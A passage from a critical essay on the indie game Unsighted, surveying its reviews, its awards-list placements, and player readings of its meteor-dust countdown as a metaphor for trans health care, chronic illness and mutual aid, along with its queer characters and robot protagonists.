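Players liked it too, with 92% of 1,566 Steam user reviews positive at one count. The number of reviews later reached 1,779. Flynn was shocked that more people weren't talking about the game. The review totals suggest a fairly small audience, though they leave out everyone who played on a console or through Game Pass, Microsoft's subscription service.

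Several outlets counted Unsighted among the best games of 2021. *Kotaku's 2021 Games of the Year* (2022) included it in an unranked list of twelve, beside expensive productions such as Halo Infinite. Den of Geek's *10 Best Games of 2021* (Byrd, 2021) ranked it tenth, and Nicole Clark praised it in Polygon's game-of-the-year coverage. Rock Paper Shotgun left it off its main list, *Our 24 favourite games of 2021* (2021), but its critic Katharine Castle named it one of the best games that readers had missed. Three years before release, Brazil's Independent Games Festival had nominated it for Best Game and Best Brazilian Game.

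### Combat, art and awkward jumps

Critics praised the combat most consistently. God is a Geek's reviewer, in *Unsighted review*, thought it had perhaps the best sense of weight in a pixel-art game since the 2018 action game Dead Cells. RPGFan's reviewer thought the enemies and levels varied enough to keep fights interesting without overwhelming the player. But Hazell (2021), in *UNSIGHTED (Switch) Review*, found that fights against larger enemies could feel stiff.

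In a review carried by Kotaku Australia, Renata Price enjoyed the heavy hits and demanding parries but saw little point in the weapon upgrades. One upgrade raised the damage of Price's fire sword from 11 to 12. Only a few weak guns benefited much, such as a rifle whose damage went from 1 to 2.

Reviewers also liked the dungeons and art. Game Informer's reviewer enjoyed marching through a lava-filled factory in a mech suit and riding rails on a giant spinning top. Hazell noticed that a glow follows Alma through the darker dungeons and keeps their colours vivid. The Fandomentals' reviewer liked the character designs but thought the cutscene art was less polished.

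The overhead view makes Alma's jumps hard to judge, because a ledge that is higher up can look the same as one that is farther back. Reviewers for Game Informer, GameSpot and Nintendo Life complained about this. A fall does no damage, but it wastes time. Moosey remembers thinking, "people are dying and I'm stuck on a jumping puzzle!!"

Flynn thought players had to spend too long in menus to change weapons. Gayming Magazine's reviewer found the screen hard to read in a busy fight because Alma's stamina appears above her head while her health is in a corner. The reviewer also lost track of the crafting, fishing, treasure hunting and pet care, then wondered whether that was deliberate, since there isn't time for everything.

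Critics disagreed most about the writing. Hazell called the narrative beautiful and the characters lovable, and Price listed the character writing among the game's strengths. Flynn found some of it awkward. COGconnected's critic gave the game 90 out of 100 but wished, in an excerpt on OpenCritic, that better writing had made the characters easier to love. English isn't the makers' first language, which may explain some clumsy phrasing, but it wouldn't explain why one Portuguese-language critic, also excerpted on OpenCritic, found the narrative underdeveloped.

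### Meteor dust as medicine

Some players who responded most strongly to the characters saw their own lives in them. Price wrote that Unsighted is either about being transgender or about chronic illness, and admitted not always knowing the difference.

Price took four drugs a day, three for hormone therapy and one for narcolepsy, a disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness. Price had gone more than a week without the narcolepsy medicine because a new insurer refused to cover it, and was sleeping over 13 hours a day and had written only 500 words in three days. When medicine runs low, Price saves it for the days when being alert matters most, much as a player decides when to use meteor dust.

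Price also noticed that automatons become sluggish, despondent and pained in their last 24 hours, so the decline shows in their behavior as well as in the number beneath their names. This resembles Price's account of going without medicine, when "thinking feels like drowning."

Price argues that the problem for trans patients is access rather than scarcity. Lupron, which Price considers the best drug for blocking testosterone, is in sufficient supply, but most insurers won't cover it as hormone therapy because cheaper drugs are available. Arcadia's humans likewise created the shortage of Anima by sealing off the meteor.

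By this logic, Anima resembles prescription medicine more than dust does. Dust is more like the hormones that, according to Price, many trans people order from online pharmacies without a prescription. It is a limited supply that people find for themselves because they can't rely on the official one.

The comparison with hormone therapy is limited, because losing access to hormones doesn't destroy a trans person's mind. Illness fits that part of the story better, at least when it affects thought or wakefulness. This may be why Price didn't choose between the two readings. In their running list of the year's best games, Kotaku's staff described the game's subject as "community, disability, and finding meaning at the end of the world," and didn't mention gender.

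Price found hope in the village doctor, Stephen, who sells the chips that change Alma's abilities. Stephen uses a wheelchair because his makers designed him that way, which Price attributes to humans modelling the automatons on people of every kind. Price thinks Stephen understands how to care for the villagers because he is one of them. Price also sees the chips as health care that automatons control themselves and use to feel at home in their bodies. Moosey had a similar response to Tobias, the dog lover who dislikes the arm he came with. Moosey thought many trans and nonbinary people would recognise the feeling, but added that a person who needs a prosthetic limb is the more literal parallel.

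Moosey writes in an essay that the countdowns brought to mind the AIDS crisis, in which many survivors lost most of their queer friends while the US government did little to help. They also reminded Moosey of the laws against trans people that American states were passing in 2023, and of waiting for the next treatment for a chronic illness.

Pixel told Rock Paper Shotgun that many players had taken the dust, and the lack of it, to represent the difficulty of getting medical treatment as a trans person. She said both makers deal with that difficulty every day, and gave the players' reading as an example of how the game reflects its makers "more than we could have predicted". Her wording suggests they recognised the meaning afterwards and hadn't designed the dust around it.

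After writing most of the essay, Moosey looked up interviews with the makers and learned that the countdown came from Pikmin. Moosey describes the "mental whiplash" but kept the interpretation. This seems reasonable, because the makers put the countdown in a story where a hostile power controls what people need to survive, and players can respond to that wherever the rule came from. The makers also told Rock Paper Shotgun that the world can mean many things and that they prefer not to explain too much.

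### What neighbours owe each other

The Linkcable essayist, who is also trans, starts from the same shortage but focuses on how neighbours respond to it. The essayist sees people raising money online for rent or life-saving health care almost every day, and feels obliged to help where possible. Activists call this mutual aid, where people who are short of something share what they have instead of waiting for an institution to provide it.

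Alma's quest could end the shortage for everyone, but some of her neighbours may not last that long. The essayist asks what a better future is worth if the people who need it most aren't there to see it.

Price writes that choosing between two neighbours also affects the rest of the village. Saving Stephen helps everyone he treats, while saving Teresa, the cog farmer, mostly helps Teresa. Price counts about 200 hours for Alma at the start and about 100 for Teresa. Price and Moosey both say the characters' best rewards take four doses, one more than TV Tropes lists.

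This concern with sharing explains the essayist's view that want controls the unsighted. Like the villagers who refuse to help without payment, the unsighted put want before their community, but far more extremely.

This reading is a little unfair to the unsighted, who never chose to put themselves first. If their craving represents selfishness, the story blames people for what deprivation did to them. The craving makes more sense as a warning that enough deprivation could make anyone dangerous to their neighbours. That would also fit the automatons who hide before they turn, since they still care about other people.

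The essayist and Price both found the ending hopeful, but Price thought it left more undone. Although Alma ends Arcadia's Anima shortage, Price points out that humans still hold power and that automatons in other occupied cities still lack Anima. TV Tropes' contributors believe nearly all the humans have turned into monsters by then, so they would presumably see less left to fight.

### A happy ending for queer characters

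Almost all the characters are queer, though nobody in the game labels them. Kuhnke, who interviewed the makers for Eurogamer, badly wanted the characters to have a happy ending because stories about queer people so often end in misery. As a player, Kuhnke could try to bring one about by keeping them alive, while the audience of most stories can only hope for it.

The headline of Kuhnke's article came from Dias's answer. She said that no single work could capture every queer experience and that the makers hadn't tried to. They had written about their own, which has plenty of sombre moments, but she called the game "also a story about happiness". Kuhnke accepted this, and thought that unhappy endings often come from writers who are neither gay nor trans, while the sad moments in Unsighted never felt gratuitous.

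Gayming Magazine's *UNSIGHTED developers reflect on queer experiences within their work* connects the exchange to a dispute over Boyfriend Dungeon, a dating game that upset some queer players with a character who stalks the hero. The writer asks whether queer developers should be free to tell messy stories, and takes Dias's reply as a yes, because everyone's experience is different. But Dias was explaining what she and Pixel had drawn on, and didn't say that players who want gentler stories are wrong to ask for them.

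Other players were glad to see the central couple. The reviewer for The Fandomentals, a lesbian, found it refreshing to play a gay heroine in an action game, since she was used to finding them mainly in text-heavy games and BioWare's games. Hazell, whose review calls Raquel "Roxanne" throughout, also welcomed the romance but thought the game only hinted at it. The lovers' kiss in the ending makes it fairly plain.

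### Robots who are robots

Many reviewers described the automatons as robots and didn't interpret them further. In PC Gamer, Macgregor joked that humans would rather their vacuum cleaners and mining rigs didn't start "demanding rights." RPG Site's reviewer similarly explained the war as a reaction to creations that had gained wills of their own. Common Sense Media's reviewer observed that the humans are the evil influence and the robots need saving.

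These are brief summaries of the premise, so they don't show that their writers rejected other meanings. No one developed them into a longer argument about robots' rights. There appears to be no academic study of Unsighted, and no discussion of it in writing about real AI systems.

The symbolic readings depend on the literal one, in which the automatons have minds. If they had no minds, giving them dust would be more like charging a battery than treating a patient, and keeping it from them would wrong nobody. Price can compare the humans to an uncaring health system only because the automatons have something to lose. Price's review describes them as having "to learn their own names only to lose them."

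Players can feel the loss of an automaton without reading it as a symbol. Juno Stump (2021), in Retroware's *Review: Unsighted*, treats the automatons as robots throughout, yet found that losing one felt like losing someone.

The readings do lead people to ask different questions. A player interested in machine minds might wonder how anyone in Arcadia could tell that a robot had become conscious, but one who sees the automatons as trans or ill people has no reason to ask, since such people obviously have minds. The story suits the second player better, because its characters don't seem to ask either. It is less relevant to another of Price's complaints, that doctors often don't believe what queer and disabled patients tell them, because Arcadia's humans seem to know what the automatons are losing.

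The readings come closest to conflicting over the unsighted. If the unsighted still feel want, as the Linkcable essayist thinks, Alma kills a person whenever she fights one, possibly a neighbour she withheld dust from. Price's comparison with medicine works whether or not the unsighted are still people, because the treatment came too late either way.
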